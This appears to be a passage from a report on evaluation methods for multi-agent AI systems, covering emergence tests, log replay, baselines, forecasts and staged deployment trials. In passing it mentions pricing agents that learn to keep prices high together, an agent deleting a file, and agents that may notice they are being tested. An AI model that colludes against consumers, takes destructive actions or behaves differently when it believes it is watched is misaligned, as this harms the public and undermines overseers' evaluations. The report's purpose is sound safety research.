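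*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measures emergence by testing whether the state of the whole group predicts the group's future better than the states of its members do separately. For example, we have to see both of two tossed coins to know whether they match, because either coin alone gives no information about that. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use this approach generally, and describes experiments by Riedl in which groups of ten agents passed such a test while guessing a number together. The method can distinguish agents that play complementary parts from agents that merely act alike. It does not measure whether the emergent behavior is harmful or how often it will occur in use.

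### Ways to strengthen the inference

The best evidence for a cause comes from varying one factor alone, which is harder than it sounds. Calvano and colleagues reduced the discount factor, δ, to test whether sellers need to care about future profits. The profit gain fell, as theory predicts, from over 80% to 16%, but it rose slightly when they reduced δ further. This is probably because δ also appears in the learning rule, so changing it alters how fast sellers learn as well as how patient they are.

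Ezaki and colleagues checked for hidden differences of this kind by setting the coupling to zero, so that agents' choices could not move them. The runs were then identical under all three descriptions. They also counted their evidence conservatively, by the six independent starting arrangements rather than the 122,400 responses from GPT agents. Even when all six arrangements favoured the same description, the probability of such agreement by chance was 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%.

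Replaying logged states shows how an agent responds to situations that really arose. An operator could take the moment before a robotaxi stalled or an agent deleted a file, change one detail and ask the agent to choose again. If the logs come from real use, the agent has less reason to suspect a test. Operators should fix the rule for selecting states before they see the responses, as Ezaki and colleagues did, or they may pick the cases that fit their theory. Replay cannot test feedback, because the agent's new choice does not change what the other agents do next. To study feedback, researchers have to let the agents interact again from the logged state.

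Baselines, such as the students' choices in the crisis exercises, show how much of a result is due to the agents. People in a human baseline should have the same information, time limits and powers as the agents. Random behaviour is another useful baseline. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that pairs of sellers with random strategies returned to their old prices after a disturbance 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained pairs. Without the random baseline, readers could overestimate how strongly a return to the old price indicates learning.

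Forecasts prevent researchers from adjusting a theory to fit the outcome. The petrol study did not test a forecast, because stations adopted the software three years before Calvano and colleagues published their results. A useful forecast would have specified which markets would see higher margins, by how much and by when. Such a forecast can be proved wrong quickly. Suppose a simulation predicts failure in 2% of tasks, or four of the first 200 real tasks. If 12 fail, the forecast is almost certainly too low, because a true rate of 2% would produce that many failures only about once in a thousand times.

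Staged trials connect these methods to deployment. Reid and colleagues recommend gradually increasing a system's exposure to possible harm, and combining simulations with observed data, baselines and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. An operator might first record the actions agents would take without carrying them out, then let a few agents act under strict limits, then expand the trial. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (September 2026) calls for shared test environments, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Operators would need these to compare the results of each stage with the forecast.

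Each stage needs enough independent trials to justify moving to the next stage. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 trials, an operator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Events with a shared cause do not count as separate trials, so the thousands of dark traffic lights that Waymo's cars crossed in San Francisco count as a single test of how the fleet handles a power cut.

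A trial must also match how the agents will learn in use. If a regulator tested pricing algorithms with learning switched off, against others they had not trained with, it would see low prices and might approve them for use. The same algorithms could still learn to keep prices high in the market. The test should therefore include a period with learning switched on.

The best way to measure the effect of deployed agents is to choose at random where to introduce them, but randomizing individual agents can hide effects that come from interaction. If a trial gave pricing software to one station in each two-station market, the German results suggest that margins would not change. The trial would have to randomize whole local markets, with every station in a chosen market adopting the software.
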